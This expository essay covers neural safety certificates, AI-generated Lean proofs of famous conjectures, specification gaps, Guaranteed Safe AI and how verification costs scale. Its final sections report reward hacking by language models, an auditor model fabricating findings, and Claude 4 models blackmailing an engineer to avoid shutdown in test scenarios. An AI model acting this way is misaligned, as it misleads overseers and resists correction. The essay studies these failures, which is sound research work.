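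For example, the certificate for the cart on the numbered track had the values 1, 3 and 9 at positions 1, 2 and 3, and guaranteed arrival with probability 0.95.

| Where the dynamics changed | Lowest V there | Guarantee that survives |
|---|---|---|
| Position 3 | 9 | 0.89 |
| Position 2 | 3 | 0.67 |
| Position 1, the start | 1 | 0 |

These figures are conservative. The cart moves from position 1 to position 2 only one time in five, so even if position 2 had become a pit, it would arrive safely with probability 0.8.

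Lutz and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot in a warehouse of nine rooms. One certificate guaranteed that the robot would get from room 4 to room 5 without hitting a wall, with probability 0.88. After an unknown change in room 2, which is not on that route, 0.70 of that remained. For the longer trip from room 0 to room 8, the robot's usual route went through room 2, and its guarantee fell to zero. Without any new training, the method found another route, through rooms 3, 4 and 7, with a guarantee of 0.33, which is poor for a working robot.

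Certifying a single task from scratch took about 15 minutes on average, and reusing the old certificate cut the computation by a factor of about a thousand. Reused certificates also gave a higher guarantee for the long trip than certificates trained from scratch, averaging 0.38 against 0.20 over changes in seven different rooms. Retraining that began from the old certificates did slightly better, at 0.42.

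All this depends on the change being local. Worn tyres alter the dynamics everywhere, including at the start, where V is at most 1, so no guarantee remains. Someone must also notice the change and identify where it applies, and the certificate doesn't help with either.

### Which theorem was proved

Pure mathematics has no physical system to model and nothing to deploy, so the specification gap appears there almost in isolation. This gap mattered a good deal in the autumn of 2026, when AI systems proved several famous conjectures in Lean.

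The Navier–Stokes equations describe the flow of fluids. One of the Millennium Prize Problems asks whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down, with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time. The official problem has four alternatives. Proving A or B would show that flows stay smooth, and proving C or D would show that some flow breaks down. On 8 September, OpenAI announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) that its agents had proved C and D. About 10,000 agents found the proof in 88 hours, and a second model wrote and checked the Lean version in another 17 hours.

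OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes* proves that, for any positive viscosity, a smooth force confined to a limited region of space and a limited time can drive a fluid from rest to unbounded speeds while the fluid's energy stays bounded.

Almost all the difficulty comes from requiring the force to be smooth. Without that requirement, one could choose any incompressible flow that blows up and calculate the force that would produce it, and the equations would hold by construction. The hard part is finding a flow for which the separate terms in the equations grow without limit but cancel so exactly that the remaining force stays smooth through the blowup. If the Lean statement had left out the smoothness requirement, a trivial proof would have passed every check.

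The force matters too, because alternatives A and B concern a fluid with no outside force, while C and D allow one. The September theorem therefore proved C without disproving A, and an unforced fluid might still always stay smooth. A breakdown under an applied force meets the prize's terms as officially worded, though The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* treated this as an open question. But many people had wanted to know whether a fluid can break down through its own motion, and the theorem did not answer that.

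Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge answered that question on 20 November, with heavy use of AI and a Lean version of their proof. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Terence Tao (2026) reports that they built an approximate solution numerically and then proved that an exact one lies nearby. He calls their paper technically readable but thinks it needs more work to be a properly written proof.

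The headline "AI solves Navier–Stokes" would have been fair in both months, but for different theorems. The same confusion was possible for the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity. In September, OpenAI's agents had proved breakdown without a force, and Buckmaster and Alpöge had proved it with one. Specialists were unlikely to mix these up. In *Localisation and compactness properties of the Navier–Stokes global regularity problem*, Tao (2013) had proved which versions of the Navier–Stokes problem imply which others, with and without a force. People in less studied fields have no such account of how similar statements are related.

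### What human reviewers add

The formal statement of the Navier–Stokes problem is fairly short, since the equations are explicit. The problem about quantum Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe the strong nuclear force, is harder to state. It is to show that such a theory exists as a mathematical object, so a formal version has to define what would count as one.

After OpenAI produced a Lean proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists, five experts formed a committee to examine it. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) wrote on 3 November that they were checking whether the definitions and problem statements matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and whether the formal proof matched the informal account. They relied on the computer to check the logic. By 25 November they had found that the theorem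 OpenAI offered as the test of its claim was "initially a bit too ..." to establish that the constructed theory was Yang–Mills theory. They wrote stronger tests, and the construction passed those as well.

No proof checker could have detected this problem, because the weak theorem was true and its proof was valid. Finding it required reviewers who knew what Yang–Mills theory is supposed to be. They also found that the submission did not properly credit the earlier work it was built on, which no formal check covers. In their view, the hard question for a problem like this is "whether the theorem proved is the one announced". The review took some of the leading people in the field several weeks, and few formal specifications will ever get that much attention.

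The Riemann hypothesis needed much less. The hypothesis is that the zeros of a certain function, apart from some well-understood ones, all lie on a single line. On 20 November Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released a proof of it, and of a generalization, that he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean, with no accompanying paper. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

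The Lean community certified the proof within a day. In the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), they describe four checks:

- The formal statement of the hypothesis is correct. It was already part of Mathlib, the shared library of formal mathematics, and experts had vetted it.
- The code compiles, as dozens of people confirmed.
- The code proves that statement. Somewhere in 17 million lines, a familiar name could have acquired a new definition. So members wrote a separate file that contained only the statement and depended only on Mathlib, and used two independent tools to compare it with the theorem Alpöge had proved.
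- The proof is valid, according to several proof checkers written by different people.

The first and third checks deal with the specification gap, and only the first required human judgement. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ran his own checks on the 175,187 files and published an explanation of why their theorems match what mathematicians mean. The generalized hypothesis took more thought because the release used its own wording for it.

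Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* examines what each clause of that wording excludes. In two of the statements, a strict inequality excludes zeros that lie on the edge of the region. If "greater than" were "greater than or equal to", those zeros would count and both statements would be false.

That slip would have done little harm, since nobody can prove a false statement in a sound system. It is worse if a clause excludes too many cases, because the theorem becomes easier to prove and less valuable, and the checker still accepts it. A failed proof tends to expose a statement that is too strong, but somebody has to read carefully to notice one that is too weak, like the first Yang–Mills test.

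The Riemann proof is probably the best example so far of what supporters of the oversight argument hope for. Mathematicians accepted a result that nobody could have checked by reading the proof, and people needed to check only about twenty lines. But those lines were unusually easy to trust, because mathematicians had agreed for more than a century on what the hypothesis says, and the main statement was in Mathlib before anyone had a proof.

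### Programs that come with proofs

Software rarely starts from an agreed statement to prove. The success rates that Tegmark reported for AI-written programs with proofs measure how often an AI system met the specification it was given, so they don't show whether the specifications were right.

Even sorting a list takes some care to specify. Suppose an AI system must supply a sorting program with a proof that the program meets its specification, and the input is 30, 10, 20.

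| Requirement | A useless output that meets it |
|---|---|
| The output is in order | An empty list |
| It also has the same length as the input | 1, 2, 3 |
| Every item in it also occurs in the input | 10, 10, 10 |
| Each item occurs exactly as often as in the input | None |

A program for each of the first three rows could have a valid proof covering every list. Most programmers would spot the problem here because they know what sorting is. But a payroll system or a medical device may have hundreds of requirements, written by people who each understood only some of them.

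Ammann argues that as AI systems take over the search for proofs, trust concentrates in the specifications and the assumptions around them, so people have to audit those carefully. Ammann also cites a 2026 paper by Shuvendu Lahiri whose title calls formalizing intent "a grand challenge". Safeguarded AI funds tools that help with the audit by pointing out edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. In the sorting example, such a tool might respond to the first requirement with a program that always returns an empty list, and the user would then add the second. This is the learner and verifier loop with the roles changed. A person proposes a specification, a computer looks for a plainly unwanted program that satisfies it, and the person improves the specification each time the computer finds one. But only the person can judge that a program is unwanted, and no search can establish that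 the person has thought of everything.

Good specifications are possible in some areas. Ammann cites HACMS, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, in which formally verified components such as the seL4 microkernel, the core of an operating system, withstood sustained attack on real machines, including a manned helicopter. The attackers were free to look for anything the specifications had missed, so their failure is better evidence that the specifications were good than the proofs alone. Labour was the limit then, because proof effort grew steeply with the size of the system. AI systems can now supply much of that labour. For example, OpenAI's model formalized and checked a 166-page argument in 17 hours.

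In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), the programme's founding director David Dalrymple argues that feedback from a proof checker is much harder for an AI system to game than feedback from tests, since the program has to be correct in all cases, not only the tested ones. This holds as long as the specification is right. If a sorting program's specification requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it.

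### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple is also the first author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), the best-known attempt to extend this kind of assurance to AI systems in general. It proposes giving AI systems a quantitative safety guarantee that depends on three components. A *world model* describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and a *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* establishes that the system satisfies the specification relative to the world model, either with a proof or with a weaker assurance such as a sound upper limit on the probability of a violation.

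Neural certificate synthesis has the same components. For the pendulum, the world model is the pair of equations and the specification is "never touch the shelf". The proposal requires far more of the world model, which should cover every future effect of the AI system that is relevant to the specification and, where feasible, err on the side of including too much. The world model may also be a set of models or a probability distribution over them, to allow for uncertainty about which one is right.

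Sceptics object that nobody has such a world model, or an adequate definition of harm, for a general-purpose AI system. For example, an assistant that answers questions from the public has most of its effects through what readers do next. The world model would therefore have to predict how people respond to text, and the specification would have to state which responses count as harm. Somebody who quits a job after talking to the assistant may be better or worse off, and reasonable people may disagree about which.

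Cautious assumptions make this worse, for the reason Seshia and colleagues gave about traffic. If the model allows readers to do anything with any answer, every answer might lead to disaster, and the verifier can approve only an assistant that never replies. With a narrower model, somebody has to justify what was left out without a proof.

Doubt about the models also limits how far a proof can lower the bound on overall risk. Suppose a verifier proves that the chance of serious harm is at most 1% in every model considered, and experts put the chance that all the models miss something important at 5%. The overall risk could then be as high as 5.95%, and 5 percentage points of that come from the experts' doubt. If a better proof cut the 1% to one in a million, the overall risk could still be about 5%.

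One reply from supporters, found in the proposal itself, is that the world model need not be complete. How much detail it needs depends on the specification and on where people use the system. To prove that a program never reads another user's files, for example, the world model only has to describe the computer and its operating system. This is a strong reply for harms that people can specify that precisely. It doesn't cover the harms from advanced AI that worry many people most, such as manipulation, because the world model would have to describe human minds.

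Another reply is that AI systems can learn the world model. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes agents that refine a predictive model as they act and build a simpler symbolic version that a verifier can analyse. It cites earlier results in which researchers measured the error of these simplified models and used learned dynamics to improve an agent's behaviour with a safety guarantee. This could make the models much less work to build. But a model's error may be larger in situations the agent has never encountered than in its past experience, just as the steepest slope in the data may be lower than the true Lipschitz constant. There is also the least data on the rare situations that cause disasters.

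Ammann suggests specifications that limit the probability of a harmful outcome relative to what it would have been had the system done nothing. An AI system that runs a power grid would then not have to prevent every blackout, only avoid adding to the risk. Such a specification doesn't require a description of an ideal world, but it does require a list of harmful outcomes and a model of the world without the system. Ammann also wants the people affected to help decide which risks are acceptable. Their participation would make a specification more legitimate and might well bring in harms that engineers overlook, but it wouldn't guarantee that the list is complete.

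These replies seem convincing for an AI system with a narrow job, such as controlling a valve or filtering network traffic. The objection still mostly holds for an assistant that talks to millions of people about any subject.

### Where Safeguarded AI stands

Safeguarded AI, which has £59 million from ARIA, is the largest practical test of these ideas, and its aims have changed. Its original thesis, in early 2024, was that frontier AI could do valuable work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees. Demonstrating this was meant to help build agreement that people should deploy powerful AI only through a verifiable "gatekeeper", which would block anything it could not show to be safe.

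In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the part of the programme that would have given one organization £18 million for machine learning research. Dalrymple explained that each new frontier model had exceeded his expectations, so he now expected many of the capabilities he had planned to fund to arrive without that funding. The agency later dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, those projects were meant to demonstrate a much safer way to deploy AI than a general-purpose chat interface, on the hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk models openly available. Developers did make such models openly available, and ARIA describes the hypothesis as falsified.

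Ammann, who has since taken over as director, adds that international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely. The programme now concentrates on mathematical tools for fleets of AI agents and on cybersecurity. None of these reasons concerns the difficulty of modelling the world, but the new focus largely avoids that difficulty, since in cybersecurity much of the relevant world is software, which people can describe exactly. The change also narrows what success would prove. Verifying a firewall written by an AI system would show that people can rely on the firewall, but not that they can rely on the AI system. One of the open questions Ammann lists for the programme is how much its approach still depends on the AI agents being aligned and reliable.

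By December 2026 ARIA was accepting proposals from teams that would use AI to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs of its main security properties. The teams must state their assumptions and the kinds of attack they consider. They work in eight-week cycles, and a separate red team attacks each verified system. If the proofs are valid, the red team can succeed only by using an unlisted kind of attack, violating an unspecified property, or exploiting a difference between the verified code and the running system.

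## How the cost of verification grows

Even with a sound verifier and the right specification, the check takes computation. The amount depends on the size of the networks and, even more, on the number of variables that describe the system's state. A pendulum has two, and a realistic model of a drone has about twelve.

### Counting grid points

The growth in verification work is easy to calculate for grid checking, which Chatterjee and colleagues use for random systems. The certificate V must fall on average by more than τK at every grid point, where τ is the greatest distance from any state to its nearest grid point and K reflects how steep the functions involved can be. If K is 6.8 and the smallest average decrease at any grid point is 0.05, τ must be below 0.05/6.8, or about 0.00735.

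The number of points this takes depends on the number of state variables, n. In *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024) measure the distance between two states by adding up the differences in their coordinates. Every state in a cell must lie within τ of the centre, so each coordinate can differ from the centre's by at most τ/n, which makes the cell 2τ/n wide. If every variable runs from −1 to 1, each axis needs n/τ points, or about 136n.

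| State variables | Points per axis | Points in the grid | Time at a billion points a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 272 | 74,000 | Less than a thousandth of a second |
| 4 | 544 | 9 × 10¹⁰ | A minute and a half |
| 6 | 816 | 3 × 10¹⁷ | Nine years |

A computer a thousand times faster would finish the six-variable grid in three and a half days but would need about 62,000 years for an eight-variable grid.

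Requiring a higher probability of safety, p, makes the grid even finer. Suppose the starting and unsafe states are a distance of 1 apart, so V has to rise from 1 to 1/(1 − p) over that distance. Its Lipschitz constant is then at least 19 for p = 0.95 and at least 999,999 for p = 0.999999, and K grows in proportion. Near the start V is at most 1, so it can't fall by more than 1 in a step, and the only way to satisfy the condition there is to shrink τ.

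Badings and colleagues avoid this by training the network to represent the logarithm of V, which only has to reach 3.0 in one case and 13.8 in the other. They also compute tighter Lipschitz constants and divide a cell only where a finer grid could make the condition pass. With these changes they verified guarantees as high as 99.9999%, but the number of cells still grows just as fast with n.

### Bounding whole boxes

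A verifier can save work by checking large boxes of states wherever the condition holds by a wide margin. The tool α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 verification contest, does this using a method called *branch-and-bound*. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) explains how to apply the tool to certificates. Engineers write the condition as a formula F that must be positive at every state in a box. The verifier computes a guaranteed lower limit on F over the box. If the limit is positive, the condition holds throughout the box. Otherwise, the verifier splits the box in two and tries each half.

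Suppose F = x² − x + 0.6 for x between 0 and 1, where its true minimum is 0.35. The crudest kind of bound propagation treats the two terms separately. Since x² is at least 0 and −x is at least −1, it finds that F is at least −0.4, which is too low to show that F is positive. For x between 0 and 0.5, the same reasoning gives a lower bound of 0 − 0.5 + 0.6 = 0.1, so F is positive on that half. For x between 0.5 and 1, it gives −0.15, so the verifier splits that half into two quarters, and both pass, which makes three boxes for the whole range.

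α,β-CROWN needs only one, because it keeps track of how each term depends on x. The curve x² never drops below its tangent x − 0.25, so F is at least x − 0.25 − x + 0.6. The two x terms cancel and leave 0.35. The tool does the same with a whole network. It encloses each nonlinear operation between straight lines, works backwards from the output to the inputs, and can adjust the lines to get the best limit. One such pass takes about as long as computing a gradient, and a graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of boxes at once.

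Li and colleagues describe a few other ways to reduce the work. The tool looks for a counterexample by gradient search before it attempts a proof. When it has to split a box, it can choose the side that affects the limit most. Engineers can also avoid requiring more than the guarantee needs. A stability guarantee covers a level set, but the tool accepts only boxes, so they have it prove that at each state in the box either V falls and the next state stays in the box, or V is already above the chosen level. An attempt to prove that V falls throughout the box would often fail even when a valid certificate exists.

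All this makes verification much faster, but the work still grows exponentially with the number of variables. Halving every side of a box once produces 4 boxes with two variables, 64 with six and about a million with twenty. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) presents a faster branch-and-bound method for graphics processors, which uses limits on the network's second and third derivatives, but warns that verification can still eventually become intractable as variables are added. In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) call scalability "the central obstacle" and say that current solvers can't yet handle the networks and dynamics of real autonomous systems. Barrett is also a proponent of certificates, as one of the three researchers who proposed them for AI in general.

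### The largest systems so far

The 2026 contest included 12 cases about neural safety certificates for systems with two to six state variables. Each case combined the certificate, the controller and the dynamics in one network of 1,000 to 4,000 parameters, and the time limit was about 90 seconds. Three tools solved all 12, proving six certificates valid and finding counterexamples to the other six. Chang and colleagues had checked a six-variable aircraft model in 51 seconds in 2019, though under slightly relaxed conditions. On this evidence, the number of state variables has grown slowly, and most of the progress has been in speed and in the kinds of network verifiers can handle.

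*SCORE* (2026) reports a lower limit for neural certificates with SMT solvers, which failed beyond two variables in its comparison, and a higher one for sum-of-squares methods, which reached 20. The limit of two applies to particular ways of training the certificate, since Chang and colleagues also used an SMT solver and handled more variables. The sum-of-squares certificates are polynomials, which cannot represent everything a network can.

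Verifiers can handle much larger networks if few of the inputs vary. Ladner and colleagues report contest results that show how much this matters.

| Set of cases | Parameters per network | Inputs that vary | Solved by the best tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural safety certificates | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | 12 of 12 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Generated road images | 500,000–68 million | 5 | 20 of 21 |
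| Small photographs (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |

*Reluplex* introduced the collision-avoidance networks in 2017. Some checks on them originally took days or never finished, but three tools now complete every check within about two minutes. The road-image networks generate a picture from five numbers and then estimate the distance to the car in it, so the verifier only has to split a five-dimensional box even when the network has millions of parameters. The photographs are harder partly because every pixel can change and partly because the α,β-CROWN team, which supplied this set, left out images that a basic version of its own method could verify.

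The contest's largest network, an image classifier, has 138 million parameters. In some of its cases only one pixel can vary, and in others all of them can. Even a proof that let every pixel vary would cover only small changes to one picture, while a certificate has to hold at every state in its region.

The winner solved 94% of the 3,373 cases in the main track. A deliberately minimal tool called SuperSimple, which runs a gradient search and then bound propagation without splitting, solved 1,551. It found 1,007 counterexamples, compared with the winner's 1,182, but only 544 proofs, compared with 1,982. Finding a counterexample therefore usually takes little computation, and most of the computation goes into proving that none exists.

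### Training for easy verification

The learner can choose a network that is easy to check. α,β-CROWN computes its limits through ordinary additions and multiplications, so gradient descent can raise them directly. Li and colleagues train networks this way, using a loss that measures how far the guaranteed limit in each box falls short and splitting boxes that stay undecided during training. For a simulated drone moving in a vertical plane, the resulting model was five times faster to verify than one trained on counterexamples.

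In *Training with Hard Constraints*, Kong, Escobar and colleagues (2026) remove the need for a separate check. They cover the state space with boxes, and add up the amounts by which the bounds for each box violate the conditions. If training brings that sum to zero, this proves that every condition holds throughout every box. They also show that the sum will be zero for a network that strictly satisfies the conditions, once the boxes are small enough. To limit the number of boxes, they split only the worst ones and merge neighbours where possible. The method handles continuous random disturbances, but is practical only up to about five variables.

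Networks trained this way usually perform somewhat worse. Konstantin Kaulen, one of the contest's organizers, supplied classifiers trained to be provably robust on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. One of them labelled 83.5% of the pictures correctly when it had to withstand changes of 2/255 in each pixel value, and 57.2% when it had to withstand 8/255. Ordinary networks label more than 95% correctly.

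Even these networks took a lot of computation to check. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, α,β-CROWN ran out of time on 2,994 of 60,000 images. For the smaller pixel changes, a wider network raised accuracy from 83.5% to 85.4%, but the share of undecided images rose from 6.6% to 14.3%, and the share proved robust fell from 66.0% to 60.3%. The undecided images could account for the whole fall, so these results don't show whether the wider network is less robust or only harder to check.

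### Reusing a certificate

Some large systems consist of many copies of a small one. *Neural Cooperative Reach-While-Avoid Certificates for Interconnected Systems* (Zhou, Wu and Yang, 2026) studies a line of self-driving vehicles, each described by its speed and its distance from the vehicle ahead. Training and verifying a controller and certificates from scratch took 2,223 seconds for three vehicles and 7,207 seconds for six. The process timed out for 30 vehicles and for 300. A line of 300 vehicles has 600 state variables, far too many to check directly. Zhou, Wu and Yang therefore trained on three vehicles and reused the result for the longer lines, which took no extra computing time.

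The reduction in verification work depends on giving each vehicle its own function V that involves only its neighbours. The conditions limit how fast one vehicle's V can grow because of the others, and a table of weights records these influences. Reusing results from the short line for the long one requires each vehicle in the long line to have the same dynamics and pattern of neighbours as one in the short line.

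The theorem as printed doesn't quite justify this, because it requires each vehicle in the new system to correspond to a different vehicle in the verified one, which is impossible when the new system is larger. Letting several vehicles share a counterpart preserves the conditions on each vehicle, but the line may still be unstable. For example, suppose each V shrinks at a rate equal to its own value and grows by at most 0.6 times the V of the vehicle in front plus 0.6 times the V of the one behind. These conditions guarantee that the disturbance dies out in a line of three vehicles, but in a line of six it can grow. The problem disappears if each vehicle responds only to the one ahead. In other cases, engineers can quickly check the table of weights for the full line.

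Another, less serious gap is that the margin Zhou, Wu and Yang allow for errors in their learned model of the dynamics may be too small. They base it on the largest error found on a grid of test points, but the error between those points could be larger.

An earlier study, *Scalable Synthesis and Verification of String Stable Neural Certificates for Interconnected Systems* (2025), reports similar savings. By reusing certificates, it verified a line of 50 vehicles, some driven by people, in an average of 1,108 seconds, while full retraining hadn't finished after four hours. Methods like these suit traffic, power grids and groups of identical robots. They offer little for a single large network, whose layers all have different weights.

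### Testing a sample of states

A verifier that tests random states doesn't have to cover the whole space, so its cost need not grow exponentially with the number of variables. Its approval also means less. In the hand-worked system, where x changes at the rate −x + 4y and y at the rate −y, the function V = x² + c·y² is valid only if c is above 4. Suppose the learner proposes c = 3.9999. Then

V′ = −2(x − 2y)² + 0.0002y²

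which is positive when x/y is between 1.99 and 2.01. Those states make up about 0.13% of all directions from the origin. A verifier that tests 1,000 random directions will miss them all with probability (1 − 0.00127)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 28%.

If all 1,000 tests pass, the verifier can report with 95% confidence that the condition fails in less than 0.3% of directions. That statement is true here, even though the certificate is invalid. Lowering the limit to one in a million takes about three million tests, whether the system has two variables or 500.

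A guarantee of this kind rules out large regions of failure, subject to the stated chance of an unlucky sample, but not small ones, which can still matter a great deal. In this system x/y always increases at a rate of 4, so every trajectory that starts with x/y below 1.99 crosses the narrow band where V rises. About 85% of starting directions lead through it. The crossing is harmless here because V rises by less than a millionth of y² and the system is stable anyway. But if a barrier function had a gap that narrow, every dangerous trajectory might pass through it.

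"Small" is also misleading when there are many variables, because a region with little volume can still be wide. In ten dimensions, a cube-shaped region with a millionth of the total volume is a quarter as wide as the whole space in every direction, and in 500 dimensions it is 97% as wide.

Kong and colleagues use sampling for systems with too many variables to cover with boxes. They fix most of the network and choose only the weights of its last layer, which turns the problem into a linear program that can handle a very large number of samples. This worked for systems with at least ten variables. The method guarantees, with high confidence, that the conditions hold on all but a small share of states, and they state that the guarantee does not cover the states in that share. The size of the share also depends on how the samples were drawn, so a system that spends its time in unusual states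 may encounter the exceptions much more often.

*SCORE* reached 500 variables by searching instead of sampling blindly. It takes random steps that tend towards higher values of V′, then applies extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima. In the example above, a search like this would quickly find the bad band, because V′ rises steadily towards it from either side. It could still miss a failure if V′ doesn't rise towards it, as with the hidden counterexamples in *SoundnessBench*.

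### Checking while the system runs

Engineers can also put off most of the verification until the system is operating. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu, 2025) describes a monitor that repeatedly verifies the certificate over the region just ahead of the system's current state. In the six-variable grid, a region a hundredth as wide in each direction would need about 300,000 points instead of 3 × 10¹⁷. The monitor doesn't need access to the controller, so the controller could be a network of any size.

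The proof then covers only a limited time ahead, and a warning may come when the system is already in trouble. A delivery robot can respond by stopping, but a warning helps an aircraft only if some safe action remains, and the monitor can't guarantee that one does. Henzinger and colleagues tested the approach in a single case study, on barrier functions built from ReLU networks. Monitoring is probably the best of these options for a controller that nobody can verify in advance, but operators have to accept that they will learn about some faults while the system is running.

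### Language models

The largest language models whose developers publish their size have about a trillion parameters. That is 7,000 times as many as the largest network in the 2026 contest and 250 million times as many as the contest's largest neural safety certificate. The contest included transformers, the kind of network that language models use. To make them verifiable, the designers cut them to two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters, and replaced one standard component with a simpler one. These transformers label about 60% of small photographs correctly, and the task is to prove that changing each pixel value by up to 1/255 can't alter the label. Ladner and colleagues cite early work from September 2026 on extending verifiers to large GPT models.

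A single pass of bound propagation through a trillion-parameter model might be feasible, since it takes about as much computation as a gradient. The result would probably be useless, because the errors compound from layer to layer. If each layer made the computed range just 10% too wide, 100 layers would make it nearly 14,000 times too wide. Verifiers normally reduce this error by splitting the inputs into smaller sets, but a language model has far too many possible inputs. With a vocabulary of 100,000 word fragments, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible prompts of 100 fragments. Faster verifiers won't solve this by themselves, and there would still be no formal statement of good behaviour to prove.

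One proposal is to verify a small component that sits between the model and its users. The contest includes a set of cases based on this idea, called safeNLP. A language model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and a classifier with about 4,000 parameters uses them to decide, for example, whether the user is asking if they are talking to a machine. The designers generate rephrasings of a question, draw the smallest box that contains the resulting numbers, and use the verifier to try to prove that the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the box. They suggest using verified classifiers to screen what reaches a larger system.

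Current tools can easily do this, but the proof covers only what happens after the language model has run. Nobody has proved that the next rephrasing will land inside the box, and an attacker would look for one that doesn't. The proof makes the filter more dependable on the kinds of question its designers thought of, but a user could reasonably expect "verified" to mean more than that.

Verifying a small component is more convincing when the component controls actions in a physical system. For example, a language model could propose moves for a robot arm while a verified barrier function blocks any that would bring the arm too close to a person. The work needed for the proof would depend on the number of state variables in the arm, not the number of parameters in the language model. The proof would cover only that hazard, and only if the model of the arm is accurate and a safe alternative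 is always available.

If each output must include a certificate, the work of verification depends on the output rather than on the size of the AI system, at least for proofs and programs that come with a specification. But more capable systems may produce larger outputs.

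## What happens when a learner is trained against an imperfect verifier

When a formal check requires too many resources, or nobody can write the specification, people rely on verifiers that are sometimes wrong, such as test suites, reviewers and other AI models. An error rate that is acceptable for a single decision can be too high when a learner submits thousands of candidates and trains on the verdicts.

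A sound verifier doesn't have this problem, because it never accepts an invalid certificate. It rejects every one, however many the learner submits, even if the learner is far more capable than the people who built the verifier, is hostile to them, or has a copy of the verifier's code. More search raises the chance of finding a valid certificate, while the chance of approving an invalid one stays at zero. A bug in the verifier would change this by giving the learner something to exploit.

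### How false acceptances add up

A *false acceptance* is a verifier's approval of a candidate that lacks the required property. Suppose every candidate is bad and the verifier falsely accepts each one with probability 1%, independently of the others. The chance that it accepts at least one of 100 candidates is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. With 459 candidates, the chance is 99%. Reducing the false acceptance rate to 0.1% only delays the problem, because the chance still reaches 63% after 1,000 candidates. If OpenAI's 10,000 Navier–Stokes agents had each submitted one bad proof to a fallible verifier, the verifier would have needed a false acceptance rate of about one in a million to keep the chance of any false acceptance below 1%.

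Usually some candidates are good, and the reliability of an approval depends on how rare the good ones are. The table assumes 100,000 candidates and a verifier that accepts every good one and 1% of the bad ones.

| Share of candidates that are good | Good ones accepted | Bad ones accepted | Share of approvals that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10,000 | 900 | 8% |
| 1% | 1,000 | 990 | 50% |
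| 0.1% | 100 | 999 | 91% |

The verifier is equally accurate in every row, but its approvals are least reliable on the hardest tasks, where people most want help. Supporters of fallible oversight can fairly answer that approvals become more reliable as the learner becomes more capable, because it produces more good candidates. This holds as long as its bad candidates don't also become more likely to pass.

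### Training towards a blind spot

The 63% figure depends on errors being independent. If a verifier always gives the same answer to the same candidate, 100 copies of a candidate are no more likely to get through than one. Training makes candidates more likely to get through, because it uses the verdicts to move them towards whatever the verifier accepts.

For example, in the system worked by hand earlier, V = x² + c·y² is a valid certificate only if c is above 4. Suppose a test suite replaces the formal verifier and checks only whether V falls at the states (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (1, −1). The test at (1, 1) requires c to be above 3, and the others pass for every positive c. The suite therefore wrongly approves values of c between 3 and 4. If the learner picks c at random between 0 and 10, one in seven of the suite's approvals is wrong. But if the learner starts at c = 1 and raises c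 by 0.1 after every failure, it always stops at 3.1, so every approval is wrong.

The learner needs no bad motive for this to happen. It stops at 3.1 because the feedback stops there. Starting at c = 9 would have done no harm, but on a difficult task the blind spot may well be easier to reach than a real solution.

Much of the training of current language models works this way. In *reinforcement learning* (RL), a *grader*, often an automated test or another model, scores the model's outputs, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. *Reward hacking* means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. For example, a coding model might learn to skip the difficult tests.

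*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes four controlled environments in which language models learned such shortcuts, including overstating their confidence in their answers and copying text to raise an automatic score. In some cases the ordinary performance score held steady or improved while the shortcut became more common, so developers who watched only that score would have missed the change. Some shortcuts also spread through further training or became harder to remove.

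Learned graders have blind spots too. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained an auditor model to investigate other models for hidden behaviours. They first tried rewarding it for how concerning its findings looked, then for simple success or failure on models with a planted behaviour. Under these rewards, the auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings or to report conclusions it had not established.

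### Repairing a counterexample without removing the fault

Suppose somebody notices that c = 3.1 fails at the state (1.5, 1) and adds that state to the test suite. The learner raises c to 3.8, and all five tests pass, but c is still too small and V still rises at (2, 1). A formal verifier would have caught this failure, as well as any new fault the repair introduced, because it searches the whole region again after every change.

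A flexible learner may fix its failure on a counterexample without improving more generally. For example, a sorting program that fails on the list 30, 10, 20 can pass next time by storing the answer for that list.

Anthropic met a version of this problem with its Claude 4 models, which sometimes chose seriously harmful actions in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to prevent their own shutdown. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4 chose the harmful action 22% of the time on average across three scenarios, which involved blackmail, sabotaging research and framing somebody for a crime. Training the model on about 10,000 invented cases with the same structure, in all of which the AI declined the harmful option, reduced the rate only to 15%.

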